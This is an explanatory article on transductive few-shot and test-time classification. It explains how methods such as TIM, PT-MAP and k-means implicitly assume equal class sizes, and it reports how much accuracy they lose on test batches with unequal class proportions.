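# Classifiers that learn from the test batch when its class proportions are unknown

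## What does a classifier gain by looking at the whole test batch?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Engineers usually train it on labelled examples and then run it on new inputs one at a time, so its label for one photograph does not depend on the others in the batch. Such a classifier is inductive, meaning that it learns a general rule in training and applies that rule to each new input. A transductive classifier labels a group of unlabelled inputs jointly, using the statistics of the whole group. Vladimir Vapnik brought this idea into computer science in the 1990s, arguing that someone who needs answers only for particular cases should not first solve the harder problem of finding a rule for every possible case.

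Suppose an ecologist wants to sort 75 photographs from a camera trap into five species, and has labelled a few other photographs of each species, perhaps one or five. Unknown to her, the 75 show 35 deer, 20 boar, 12 foxes, 6 badgers and 2 lynxes. These 75 photographs are the test batch. Papers on few-shot learning, the study of classifiers that get only a handful of labelled examples per class, call the batch the query set and the labelled photographs the support set. The usual few-shot test also has 75 unlabelled images, but they are split equally, with 15 in each of five classes.

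### How unlabelled images move a prototype

Modern image classifiers rarely compare pixels. A neural network called an encoder turns each photograph into a feature vector, a list of a few hundred numbers or more, and photographs with similar content get similar lists. The simplest classifier on top of an encoder represents each class by a single point in this feature space, the prototype, which is usually the mean of the labelled examples:

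wₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ zᵢ

The sum runs over the nₖ labelled examples of class k, and zᵢ is the feature vector of example i. An unlabelled photograph j then gets the class whose prototype lies nearest:

ŷⱼ = the class k with the smallest ‖zⱼ − wₖ‖²

If the procedure goes on to treat this prediction as though it were a true label, the prediction is a pseudo-label.

If a classifier has only one labelled photograph of a lynx, its prototype for the class includes that photograph's quirks, such as an odd angle or dusk light. The test batch can partly correct this. If the deer photographs form a dense cloud in feature space and the one labelled deer sits at its edge, the classifier can find the cloud without labels and shift the deer prototype towards the middle. This works to the extent that the cluster assumption holds. *Transductive Information Maximization For Few-Shot Learning* (Boudiaf, Masud and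 colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the assumption in which the boundaries between classes should not run through dense regions of the unlabelled data. The machine-learning researchers Mey and Loog consider the assumption very strong, because its formal version allows exponentially fast learning.

A cloud may also collect photographs taken at night, or in front of the same rock, and have little to do with species. *Behavioral Affinity Transduction for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pet album in which a blanket partly hides one beagle. A clear photograph of another beagle could help to label the hidden one, but a photograph of a terrier in the same room may look more similar because of the background.

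The usual way to use the clouds is a loop, which Rahman, Rohan and colleagues (2026) describe step by step in *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*. They compute the prototypes from the labelled images and give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label. Then they recompute each prototype as the mean of its labelled images and the images that currently carry its pseudo-label, and reassign the batch to the new prototypes. Their controlled experiments run the loop for two rounds, in a feature space that they first transform with a nearest-neighbour graph. The gains are largest with one labelled image per class.

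Wrong pseudo-labels can pull a prototype towards the wrong cluster, and this happens far more easily to a class with few members in the batch than to a class with many. In the camera-trap example, suppose there is one labelled photograph per species, both lynxes get the right pseudo-label, and four deer are wrongly pseudo-labelled "lynx". The new lynx prototype is the mean of seven photographs, four of which show deer. Losing those four photographs barely changes the deer prototype, which still averages 32 photographs of deer.

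The gain from unlabelled examples can be large. In *Knowledge Fermentation*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) ran inductive and transductive classifiers on 14 image and text datasets, using eight encoders with fixed weights. With one labelled example per class, their method averaged 65.8% accuracy with unlabelled examples and 52.4% without them, in which case it reduces to the plain prototype rule. The gain of 13.4 points fell to 11.1 with two labelled examples per class, 6.9 with four and 1.7 with sixteen.

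Their method moves the prototypes and also estimates the directions in which examples of the same class tend to vary. But the plain loop accounts for a good part of the gain. In the same comparison, soft k-means, a variant of the loop that divides each unlabelled example among the classes according to how well it fits each, reached 61.1% with one labelled example. With sixteen, it scored 76.9%, slightly below the 77.5% of a prototype classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples. So unlabelled examples seem to serve mainly as a substitute for missing labels, and using them crudely can do harm once there are enough labels.

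These figures do not transfer directly to the ecologist, because each task in the study contained all the classes of its dataset, between 8 and 200, and the unlabelled set was the whole test split, up to 10,000 examples. On a subset of the datasets, with one labelled example per class, the gain was 5.6 points with five unlabelled examples per class and 14.3 points with fifty. A batch of 75 has fifteen per class on average, so the gain might fall between those two if the classes are of similar size. On the standard five-class tests, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, found that the best transductive methods outperform inductive ones by up to 10%.

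One drawback of joint labelling is that the label of a fox photograph can change depending on the other images in the batch, which never happens with an inductive classifier. Joint labelling also takes longer. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues needed 0.96 seconds per task with unlabelled examples and 0.19 seconds without them.

### Three settings

Researchers use the statistics of a test batch in three settings, which differ in what is available before the batch arrives.

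The ecologist's problem is a few-shot task. The encoder has already learned from many labelled images of other classes, and a small support set provides examples of the new ones. Nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

In test-time adaptation there is no support set. A trained network is already in use on the classes it was trained for, and it changes itself, or its outputs, with the unlabelled data it meets. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, list several signals that can drive such changes. The commonest starting point is the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how undecided a probability distribution is. For an image to which the network gives the probabilities p₁ to p_K over K classes, it is

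H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With five classes and natural logarithms, an even split gives the highest possible entropy, log 5 or about 1.61. A prediction of 96% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives about 0.22. Tent, which Niu and colleagues treat as foundational, lowers the entropy of the predictions on each incoming batch by adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Lower entropy pushes the class boundaries into sparse regions, so Tent, too, relies on the cluster assumption. It also depends on confident predictions being mostly correct. Some systems reset the network after each batch or each new environment. Others keep the changes, so an early mistake can affect all later predictions.

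Vision-language models start from a list of class names. The best-known one, CLIP, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to place an image and its matching text close together in one feature space. To classify, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a fox" for each class, and CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase for class k into a vector tₖ. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, give the probability of class k for an image with feature vector f as

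p(k | image) = exp(cos(f, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, tⱼ)/τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and the temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The text vectors do the work of prototypes, and the user needs no labelled image at all.

CLIP is inductive when used this way, but its users can still exploit the batch. Huang and colleagues took batches of 75 images and pooled evidence across images with similar scores over the class names. Average accuracy across ten datasets rose from 60.75% for CLIP's direct predictions to 68.22%. Each batch contained between three and ten classes, but the list of names covered the whole dataset. The ecologist would be in the same position if she gave CLIP the name of every mammal on the continent.

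### When the mix of classes changes

The class proportions of a set of examples are the fractions of those examples that truly belong to each class. In the camera-trap batch, they are roughly 47%, 27%, 16%, 8% and 3%. In medicine, the proportion of people who have a disease is usually called its prevalence.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect a lung disease on X-rays, and 30% of the patients in its training data have the disease. A neighbourhood clinic then uses the classifier, but only 3% of its patients are ill. A diseased lung looks the same in both places. This is label shift, in which the class proportions p(y) differ between training and use but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. If an X-ray shows a shadow that is five times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, Bayes' rule gives a probability of disease of about 68% at the hospital and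 about 13% at the clinic. A classifier that uses the hospital's proportions will raise an alarm in both places, and at the clinic the alarm will usually be false.

Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look. For example, the clinic might see the same mix of patients as the hospital but have an older scanner that produces grainier pictures. Niu and colleagues formally define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) trace covariate shift to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations, and label shift to disease rates that vary between hospitals or regions. A real clinic probably has both, and Niu and colleagues note that shifts in practice often occur in combination.

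Label shift harms even ordinary inductive classifiers. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on sets in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. As the classes grew more unequal, the networks' probabilities drifted further from the true frequencies. On the 24 tasks with two classes, adjusting the networks to the new proportions lowered the error rate by a quarter on average. Only one of 53 publications that used the same datasets mentioned such an adjustment. In the camera-trap batch, the largest class is 17.5 times the size of the smallest, a greater imbalance than any Godau and colleagues tested.

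An inductive classifier's weaknesses come from its training. The clinic's classifier may be wrong too often, but the label it gives one X-ray does not depend on who else came in that day. Veilleux and colleagues make the same point about few-shot learning, where changes in the mix of the query set do not affect inductive methods because those methods never use its statistics. A transductive classifier uses the whole batch, so the mix can affect its labels.

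It helps to have a number for how far one set of proportions lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. If p is the mix of the camera-trap batch and q gives each species the same share, the divergence is about 0.31. Swapping p and q gives about 0.40, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if q gives no share to a class that p contains.

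If the ecologist knew the true proportions, she could build them into the classifier, and the clinic could do the same with its disease rate. As Veilleux and colleagues point out, she can count the labels in the support set and apply standard methods for unequal classes, but the query set has no labels yet. Counting the classifier's predictions is a poor substitute. A classifier that correctly identifies two-thirds of the photographs of each species, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four species, would label about 27 photographs as deer and 7 as lynxes when the true counts are 35 and 2.

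Many transductive methods get around the gap by assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that all classes are the same size. That assumption holds on benchmarks with 15 images of each class, but Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues regard balanced unlabelled sets as a feature of benchmarks rather than of applications. The ecologist's batch holds 35 deer and only 2 lynxes, but she can't know that without the labels she wants from the classifier.

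## Where is the assumption of equal class sizes hidden?

Few transductive methods explicitly require classes of equal size. The assumption is usually part of a formula that also serves another purpose, so it is easy to overlook and hard to remove. It appears as a term in a loss, a quota in an assignment problem, and a missing weight in ordinary clustering.

### A loss that favours even predictions

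Transductive information maximisation (TIM), the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts only the prototypes. It starts from the usual prototypes, and the probability of class k for image i depends on how close the image lies to prototype k:

pᵢₖ ∝ exp(−(τ/2) ‖wₖ − zᵢ‖²)

Averaging these probabilities over the n images of the test batch gives the predicted proportions, p̂ₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢₖ. TIM moves the prototypes, over 1,000 gradient steps per task, so as to make the following loss small:

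L = CE + H(Y|X) − λ H(p̂)

CE is the cross-entropy on the labelled examples, the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of an example's true class. It keeps the prototypes from drifting away from the labels. The conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ, is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which Tent lowers. The marginal entropy, H(p̂) = −Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ, is the entropy of the predicted proportions, and it is high when the predictions spread over many classes.

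With λ = 1, the marginal entropy minus the conditional entropy is the mutual information between images and labels, hence the method's name. Suppose a classifier is certain about every photograph and labels half the batch deer and half boar. The conditional entropy is 0 and the marginal entropy is log 2, so the mutual information is log 2. If the classifier instead gave every photograph a 50% chance of each species, both entropies would be log 2 and the mutual information would be 0, meaning the labels would carry no information about the images.

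The pull towards equal classes follows in two lines from the KL divergence between the predicted proportions and the uniform proportions u = (1/K, …, 1/K):

KL(p̂‖u) = Σₖ p̂ₖ log(p̂ₖ / (1/K)) = Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ + log K

H(p̂) = log K − KL(p̂‖u)

Since log K is constant, raising the marginal entropy is the same as making the predicted proportions more equal. Veilleux and colleagues write "minimizing marginal entropy" when they draw this conclusion, but TIM maximises it, because the entropy has a minus sign in the loss.

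In the camera-trap batch, a classifier that was certain and right about all 75 photographs would have a marginal entropy of 1.30. A classifier that was certain but put 15 photographs in each species would make at least 25 mistakes and have the maximum marginal entropy, 1.61. On the two entropy terms alone, the wrong labelling scores better than the right one by 0.31λ. Boudiaf and colleagues give the marginal entropy a weight of 1 and the other two terms a weight of 0.1 each. This corresponds to λ = 10 in the formula above, so the advantage is about 3.1. They chose the low weight for the conditional entropy because its gradients can otherwise outweigh those of the marginal entropy as the predictions become confident.

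TIM cannot choose labels freely, because every probability depends on distances to the class prototypes, and the labelled examples limit how far the prototypes can move. Images that lie close to their own class and far from the others tend to stay in that class. The pull towards equal class sizes causes most of its errors among images whose class is uncertain.

A faster version of TIM makes this visible. Instead of taking gradient steps, it alternates between two formulas, one for the prototypes and one for a corrected set of class probabilities:

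qᵢₖ ∝ pᵢₖ^1.1 / √(Σⱼ pⱼₖ^1.1)

The sum under the root runs over the whole batch, so it is large for a class to which many images are already assigned. Suppose the sums are about 35 for deer and 2 for lynxes, as they would be if the current predictions were confident and mostly right. The formula then changes a photograph's probabilities from 80% deer and 20% lynx to 52% and 48%. The probability of deer falls because the batch contains many other deer, which is, if anything, a reason to raise it.

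The term is still in regular use. *Closing the Estimation Gap* (2026) uses it to keep predictions balanced across classes when recognising actions in video from a few examples. *Locally Consistent Transductive Information Maximization for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) builds on a successor of TIM that has the same term and applies it to scenes photographed from above, where there is no reason to expect as many harbours as forests.

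### A quota for every class

*Leveraging the Feature Distribution in Transfer-based Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Gripon and Pateux, 2020) introduced PT-MAP, which replaces the pull with a fixed quota. PT-MAP first reshapes the feature vectors, roughly by taking the square root of each number and scaling the vector to length 1, so that each class looks more like a bell-shaped cloud. It then treats labelling as a transport problem, in which a shipper must move goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. The images are the warehouses, the classes are the shops, and the cost Lᵢₖ of sending image i to class k is the distance between the image and the centre of the class.

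The answer is an assignment matrix M with one row per image and one column per class, in which Mᵢₖ is the part of image i that goes to class k. PT-MAP looks for the matrix with the lowest total cost Σᵢₖ Mᵢₖ Lᵢₖ, smoothed by an entropy term of strength ε, under two constraints:

Σₖ Mᵢₖ = 1/n for every image i

Σᵢ Mᵢₖ = 1/K for every class k

The row constraint only requires the method to assign every image completely. The column constraint fixes how much of the batch each class receives, which in the ecologist's case is 15 photographs' worth per species.

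The entropy term is there for speed. Without it the transport problem is a linear program, and Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, calls the cost of solving it prohibitive beyond a few hundred dimensions. With it, the solution has the form

Mᵢₖ = uᵢ · exp(−Lᵢₖ/ε) · vₖ

so that only one factor per row and one per column remain unknown. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds them by repeated rescaling, here called Sinkhorn balancing. As *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes the procedure, it multiplies each row by the desired total divided by the current total, does the same for each column, and starts again. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that the matrix this leads to is unique, even though the factors themselves are not.

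A batch of three deer photographs and one lynx photograph is small enough to work through by hand. Each photograph counts as 1, so its row must add up to 1, and each class's column must add up to 2. The table gives the deer share of each photograph, and the rest goes to the lynx. One round rescales the columns and then the rows.

| Photograph | Before balancing | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
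| Deer, clear | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| Deer, less clear | 90% | 80% | 68% |
| Deer, at dusk | 80% | 65% | 48% |
| Lynx | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Deer column total | 2.75 | 2.39 | 2.00 |

Before balancing, all four photographs have the right label. Afterward, the photograph of the deer at dusk is labeled lynx by a narrow margin, because the lynx column was below its equal share and this photograph was the easiest one to move.

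PT-MAP then uses the matrix M to update the class centres. It computes a new mean for each class, giving each labelled image a weight of 1 and each batch image a weight equal to its share in M. It moves the centre 40% of the way to the new mean with one labelled example per class, or 20% with five, and then balances the matrix again. It runs 20 to 30 rounds in all. With one labelled photograph per species, the new lynx mean has a total weight of 16, with 1 from the labelled photograph and 15 from the batch quota. The batch has only two lynxes, so at least 13 of that 16 must come from other species, however good the features are.

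The algorithm does not require equal quotas, as Hu and colleagues knew. They tested PT-MAP on 100 images from two classes in varying proportions. It did better than its inductive counterpart when they used the true proportions as column totals, and also when they specified only that each class had at least 30 images. An ecologist with 75 unlabelled photographs has neither kind of information, so the usual setting of 1/K is a guess.

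### The most that forced balance can achieve

Counting alone shows what the guess can cost. The bound that follows is elementary arithmetic and not a published experimental result. Suppose a method must hand out exactly n/K labels for each class, and class k has the true share πₖ, so that nπₖ images belong to it. The number of correct labels for class k cannot exceed the number of labels or the number of images, whichever is smaller. Summing over the classes and dividing by n gives

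accuracy ≤ Σₖ min(πₖ, 1/K)

For any two numbers, min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|)/2. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the bound becomes

Σₖ min(πₖ, 1/K) = 1 − ½ Σₖ |πₖ − 1/K|

The quantity after the minus sign is the total variation distance between the true proportions and equal ones. It is the fraction of the batch that would have to change class to make the classes equal in size.

On the camera-trap batch, the accuracy of a method that forces balance is at most (15 + 15 + 12 + 6 + 2)/75, or 67%. Twenty deer and five boar must get a wrong label even if the encoder separates the five species perfectly. If the ecologist had an inductive classifier with 70% accuracy on this batch, switching to such a method would lower her accuracy.

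Veilleux and colleagues test classifiers on batches whose class proportions they draw at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of its concentration parameter a tend to give more unequal proportions. With five classes and their value of a = 2, each class's share differs from 20% by 9.7 percentage points on average. The total variation distance from equal proportions is half the sum of the five differences, which averages about 0.24, so a classifier that assigns the same number of examples to every class can reach at most about 76% accuracy on average.

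The ceiling holds for hard assignments, in which each image counts fully towards one class, but accuracy can exceed it with soft assignments. If all three deer in the small example had started at 90% deer, Sinkhorn balancing would have left each at about two-thirds. The column totals would be equal and all four labels correct, although the ceiling for a batch of three and one is 75%. PT-MAP can benefit from this when the images of the large class are about equally clear. TIM is less able to, because its conditional entropy term drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the predicted proportions nearly match a count of labels. But TIM only penalises imbalance, so the ceiling applies strictly only when λ is very large.

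Yalabadi, Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, describe the same limit for a single class and call it marginal capacity. They use optimal transport to transfer labels from one set of cells to another measured with a different technique. In their standard setting every labelled cell has the same weight, so a class's total weight equals its share of the labelled set. The hidden assumption is therefore that the new set has the same class proportions as the labelled set. A class that is rare in the labelled set but common in the new one has too little capacity for all its new cells.

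In their data, endothelial cells ran out in this way. The method found only 5% of them, though every cell it labelled as endothelial was one. It found 95% of the cells in the largest class, but only 19% of the labels it gave for that class were right. Poor features do not explain the pattern, because on identical features a simple vote among nearest neighbours found 29.5% of the cells in one class with many missed cells, while three implementations of transport found between 0.9% and 2.0%. The missing cells went to the largest class in 30 of 33 cases, and never to the nearest class. The wrong labels kept about 85% of the usual confidence, so a user would have little warning.

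Equal totals would not have been a safe choice. They raised the average recall across classes, but on one tissue sample, recall for the largest class fell from 47.2% to 6.9% and overall accuracy from 47.7% to 34.6%. On another dataset, equal totals improved the overall result because the training proportions were even further from the truth.

### Clustering without class weights

A method can contain neither an entropy term nor a quota and still favour equal classes. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, write a whole family of transductive methods in one general form. Each method minimises

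−Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log Pₖ(fᵢ) + R(z)

where zᵢₖ is the degree to which image i belongs to class k, Pₖ(fᵢ) is the likelihood of its feature vector under a model of that class, and R is an extra term that differs from method to method. The familiar k-means algorithm, which resembles the pseudo-label loop for prototypes, is the special case in which every class is a round cloud of the same width. Zanella and colleagues point out that the likelihood part has an inherent bias towards clusters of equal size, although class size does not appear in it.

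The bias comes from precisely that omission. If deer are 17.5 times as common as lynxes, a doubtful photograph is more likely to show a deer, and Bayes' rule says to multiply each likelihood by the class's share. Let sₖ be the share of the batch that the method currently puts in cluster k. Including it changes the cost of an image in that cluster from −log Pₖ(f) to −log Pₖ(f) − log sₖ. Averaged over the batch, the extra part is −Σₖ sₖ log sₖ, which is the entropy H(s) of the cluster sizes. So

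cost without weights = cost with weights − H(s)

Leaving out the class weights has the same effect as adding TIM's marginal entropy term with λ = 1. This follows from a decomposition that Kearns, Mansour and Ng derived in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013). *Volumetric Bias in Segmentation and Reconstruction* (Boykov, Isack and colleagues, 2015) restates it as a KL penalty on the distance from equal class sizes.

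The bias affects where the boundary between two classes lies. Suppose the deer and lynx clouds each have a spread of 1 and their prototypes are 2 apart. Without weights, the boundary lies halfway between the prototypes, and about 16% of the deer fall on the wrong side. That puts about five or six deer in a cluster with at most two lynxes, so the next lynx prototype moves towards the deer and the following round captures more of them. Weights of 35 to 2 would shift the boundary by 1.4 towards the lynxes and cut the expected mistakes from about six to under two, though most of the remaining mistakes would be missed lynxes. If the prototypes were 4 apart, fewer than one deer on average would cross the halfway line. Leaving out the weights therefore does little harm when the classes are well separated, unlike imposing a quota.

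Kearns and colleagues tried this on 10,000 numbers, 95% of them from a broad bell curve around 0 and 5% from a narrow spike around 5. A version of k-means that also fits the width of each cluster split the numbers 56 to 44. The correct split was also a stable solution, but it had a higher loss. The version with class weights split them about 95 to 5.

The bias towards equal class sizes is large enough to matter in practice. Boykov and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds in 50 photographs, treating object pixels and background pixels as the two classes. The standard likelihood mislabelled 14.4% of the pixels. Removing the size bias lowered the error to 7.9%, and supplying the true sizes lowered it to 5.3%. Earlier work had reported an error of about 8% for the standard method, but it used boxes so tight that the object filled about half of each one. The two classes were then nearly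 equal in size, so the bias helped. Few-shot benchmarks with 15 images per class overstate the accuracy of transductive methods in the same way.

Some methods make only this milder form of the assumption. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues divide each unlabelled example among the classes as if all classes were equally likely, but they place no constraint on the predicted class proportions, so a class can end up with many examples or few.

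### Why removing the assumption is not enough

Deleting the marginal entropy from TIM's loss removes the preference for equal class sizes, but it also makes it easier for the classifier to collapse, which means predicting one or a few classes whatever the input. The remaining terms are the cross-entropy on the labelled examples and the conditional entropy. The conditional entropy reaches its minimum of 0 when the classifier is certain and right about every photograph, but also when it is certain that all 75 show deer. The optimization can reach the second state by moving the prototypes of the other four species far away from the batch. With one labelled photograph per species, only the cross-entropy on five examples counteracts this. Collapse is a greater danger for models that keep updating on a stream of data.

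Boudiaf and colleagues discuss an earlier method that lowers only the entropy of the predictions. It avoids putting every example in one class by taking small steps and adjusting the entire network, which is slow. With the marginal entropy in the loss, they could take large steps, adjust only the prototypes, and gain up to 10% in accuracy on balanced benchmarks. *Language-Aware Information Maximization for Transductive Few-Shot CLIP* (2025) uses the same term in vision-language models for the same reason.

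Quotas also guard against collapse. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) describes a method for sorting unlabelled images into classes that nobody has named yet. The network learns from its own pseudo-labels, so without a constraint it could put every image in the same cluster and its predictions would still match those labels perfectly. Three rounds of Sinkhorn balancing with equal totals for each cluster prevent this.

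In clustering, adding class weights removes the bias toward equal class sizes, but it also removes a protection against putting everything in one cluster. When Kearns and colleagues drew all their numbers from a single bell curve and asked for two clusters, unweighted k-means cut the curve nearly in half. The weighted version put almost everything in one cluster, which was sensible because there was only one group to find. But Boykov and colleagues warn that if the model of each class is flexible enough to fit almost any data, the unbiased cost makes a single cluster look good even when several groups exist. They advise keeping the bias for such models, or replacing it with a penalty on the number of clusters.

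Veilleux and colleagues removed the marginal entropy term from TIM and tested the method on batches with unequal class sizes, where the term does the most harm. The results were worse than with the term. Lowering λ helped a great deal, and so did replacing the KL divergence with an α-divergence that tolerates moderately unequal class sizes but still penalises a one-class solution.

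## How much accuracy is lost when class sizes are unequal?

The ceiling on forced balance assumes a perfect encoder and a rigid quota. Real encoders make mistakes, and many methods don't enforce the quota strictly, so the actual loss has to be measured on batches with classes of unequal size. The standard few-shot benchmarks had no such batches. Hu and colleagues had tested PT-MAP on two classes in varying proportions. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (2021) varied the number of labelled examples per class but kept the test batches balanced, and left the effect of unbalanced batches on transductive methods to future work. Veilleux and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the loss systematically.

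### Drawing class sizes at random

For each test task, they pick five classes and draw one random number gₖ per class from a Gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers with a shape parameter a. Dividing by the total gives the class proportions:

pₖ = gₖ / Σⱼ gⱼ

Proportions made this way follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(a−1). Multiplying the proportions by 75 and rounding gives the class sizes. For example, draws of 3.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 total 7.5, so the classes have 35, 20, 12, 6 and 2 images, as in the camera-trap batch.

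At a = 1 this density is constant, so all possible proportions are equally likely. Larger values favour proportions near 20% each, and as a grows without limit every task has 15 images per class, as in the old benchmark. Below 1 the density is highest where some classes almost vanish. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists one example draw for ten classes at each of six values. At a = 10 the shares run from 5.8% to 13.0%, and at a = 0.5 one class takes 69.3%. The draw at a = 0.1 leaves three classes with almost nothing, yet its largest class has only 44.3%. A single draw is therefore a poor guide to what is typical for a given a, and Veilleux and colleagues average each result over 10,000 tasks.

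They test at a = 2 because they consider a batch with only one class unlikely in practice. At that setting, the Dirichlet formula implies that about one task in six has a class with 35 or more of the 75 images, and about one in six has a class with two images or fewer. Roughly one task in twenty has both, as the camera-trap batch does. A class is missing entirely in fewer than one task in a hundred.

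Most methods keep their published settings. Only the settings tied to class balance, such as TIM's λ, are retuned, using separate classes and a = 1.

### The strongest method falls furthest

The table shows accuracy on mini-ImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs, with five labelled images per class and a ResNet-18 encoder. The figures for equal classes are the measured scores plus the reported losses.

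| Method | Equal classes | Unequal classes (a = 2) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-MAP | 85.3% | 67.1% | −18.2 |
| TIM, λ retuned | 83.9% | 79.8% | −4.1 |
| LaplacianShot | 82.1% | 81.6% | −0.5 |
| Entropy minimisation | 82.1% | 74.8% | −7.3 |
| BD-CSPN | 82.0% | 80.2% | −1.8 |
| SimpleShot (inductive) | 80.1% | 80.1% | none of note |

SimpleShot is a nearest-prototype classifier that does not learn from the test batch. PT-MAP is five points more accurate than SimpleShot when class sizes are equal and 13 points less accurate when they are unequal.

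LaplacianShot encourages similar images to take the same label. Martin, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets*, point out that it bases its class prototypes on the labelled images and does not update them from the batch. A large class therefore cannot pull a small class's prototype towards itself, which may be why the method loses so little accuracy here, although it still loses 4.7 points with a single labelled image per class. Entropy minimisation has no quota or balance term, yet it loses 7.3 points, so a preference for equal classes cannot be the only reason that unequal classes reduce accuracy.

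Veilleux and colleagues conclude that more than half of the transductive methods do worse overall than inductive baselines. On the mini-ImageNet test with five labels per class, six of the eight older transductive methods score below SimpleShot, an inductive baseline. But three of the six were already below it on equal classes, so unequal class sizes reversed the order only for PT-MAP, TIM and entropy minimisation. With one labelled image per class, TIM, BD-CSPN and LaplacianShot stay 2.4 to 4.3 points ahead of SimpleShot, but with twenty, all eight are behind it, LaplacianShot by only 0.1.

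PT-MAP gives the cleanest check on the ceiling of about 76% at a = 2, because its quota is rigid. Veilleux and colleagues report 20 scores for PT-MAP, over three datasets and one to twenty labels per class, and the highest is 74.0%. Going from five to twenty labelled images per class on mini-ImageNet adds only 3.3 points to PT-MAP's accuracy, compared with 6.0 to SimpleShot's. Multiplying PT-MAP's accuracy on equal classes by the ceiling gives a crude prediction of 64.7% for the test in the table. The measured accuracy is slightly higher, at 67.1%, as one might expect from a method with soft assignments.

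TIM's 79.8% is above the ceiling, which is possible only because retuning weakened its pull towards equal classes. With the λ from the original paper, TIM loses about 18 points across the benchmarks, nearly as much as PT-MAP. So the 4.1-point loss in the table applies to a user who has labelled validation tasks with unequal classes, which the ecologist lacks. *Adaptive manifold for imbalanced transductive few-shot learning* (Lazarou, Avrithis and Stathaki, 2023) reuses the protocol and the code. Its method has one loss and set of weights for balanced tasks and another for unbalanced ones, so a user would also need to know which kind of batch they had before choosing.

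Veilleux and colleagues also vary a, which controls how unequal the class sizes are, while keeping the tuned settings fixed. Most methods lose accuracy as the classes become more unequal, and TIM and PT-MAP lose it most sharply. Beyond a certain point, SimpleShot beats most of the transductive methods.

### Better encoders do not remove the loss

ResNet-18 is a small network by current standards, and better features might leave fewer doubtful images for a balance term to reassign. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on eight pairings of an image or text dataset with a fixed modern encoder. Each task had an average of 20 unlabelled examples per class, with class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Their versions of the older methods agreed with reference code on at least 99.99% of predictions, so faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain bad scores.

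When class sizes went from equal to a = 0.5, TIM lost 21.9 points of accuracy and PT-MAP lost 21.7. The paper's own method, which leaves the predicted proportions free, lost 5.6. TIM's loss is closer to the 18 points it lost with its original λ than to the 4.1 points it lost after retuning. This may be because the comparison reports the better of two configurations at each level of imbalance for methods designed for unequal or missing classes, but not for TIM.

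The losses are large, but well below the 45 points or more that a perfect encoder with forced balance would lose. Its accuracy would be only 52% to 55% at a = 0.5 with between 8 and 200 classes, the range in these datasets. Both methods lose less because neither starts near 100%, and some of the images that a quota forces into another class would have been mislabeled anyway.

The loss is larger in small batches. In a further test, the task had only 20 unlabelled examples in total, so many classes were absent. The table gives averages over one and four labels per class. The inductive rule is the paper's own classifier without the unlabelled examples, and its score varies slightly because the test examples differ.

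| Unlabelled examples | Inductive rule | TIM | PT-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in the whole task | 57.8% | 24.1% | 42.6% |
| 100 in the whole task | 56.4% | 45.1% | 44.5% |
| 20 per class, half the classes absent | 57.0% | 40.1% | 38.7% |

Suppose a task has 100 classes and 20 unlabelled images. PT-MAP's quota is then a fifth of an image per class, so it must split every image over at least five classes. TIM has no quota, but if it were certain about every image, it could assign images to at most 20 classes. Its predicted proportions can come closer to equal only if its individual predictions become less certain, which the marginal entropy term encourages.

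The failure also occurs without artificial sampling on Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs whose test set is naturally far from balanced. Averaged over five image encoders and one to sixteen labels per class, the inductive methods score between 87.9% and 90.5%, while TIM scores 70.6% and PT-MAP 65.0%. Soft k-means, which has neither a quota nor a marginal term, reaches 90.4%, so its lack of class weights does little visible harm here.

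### When equal sizes are the right guess

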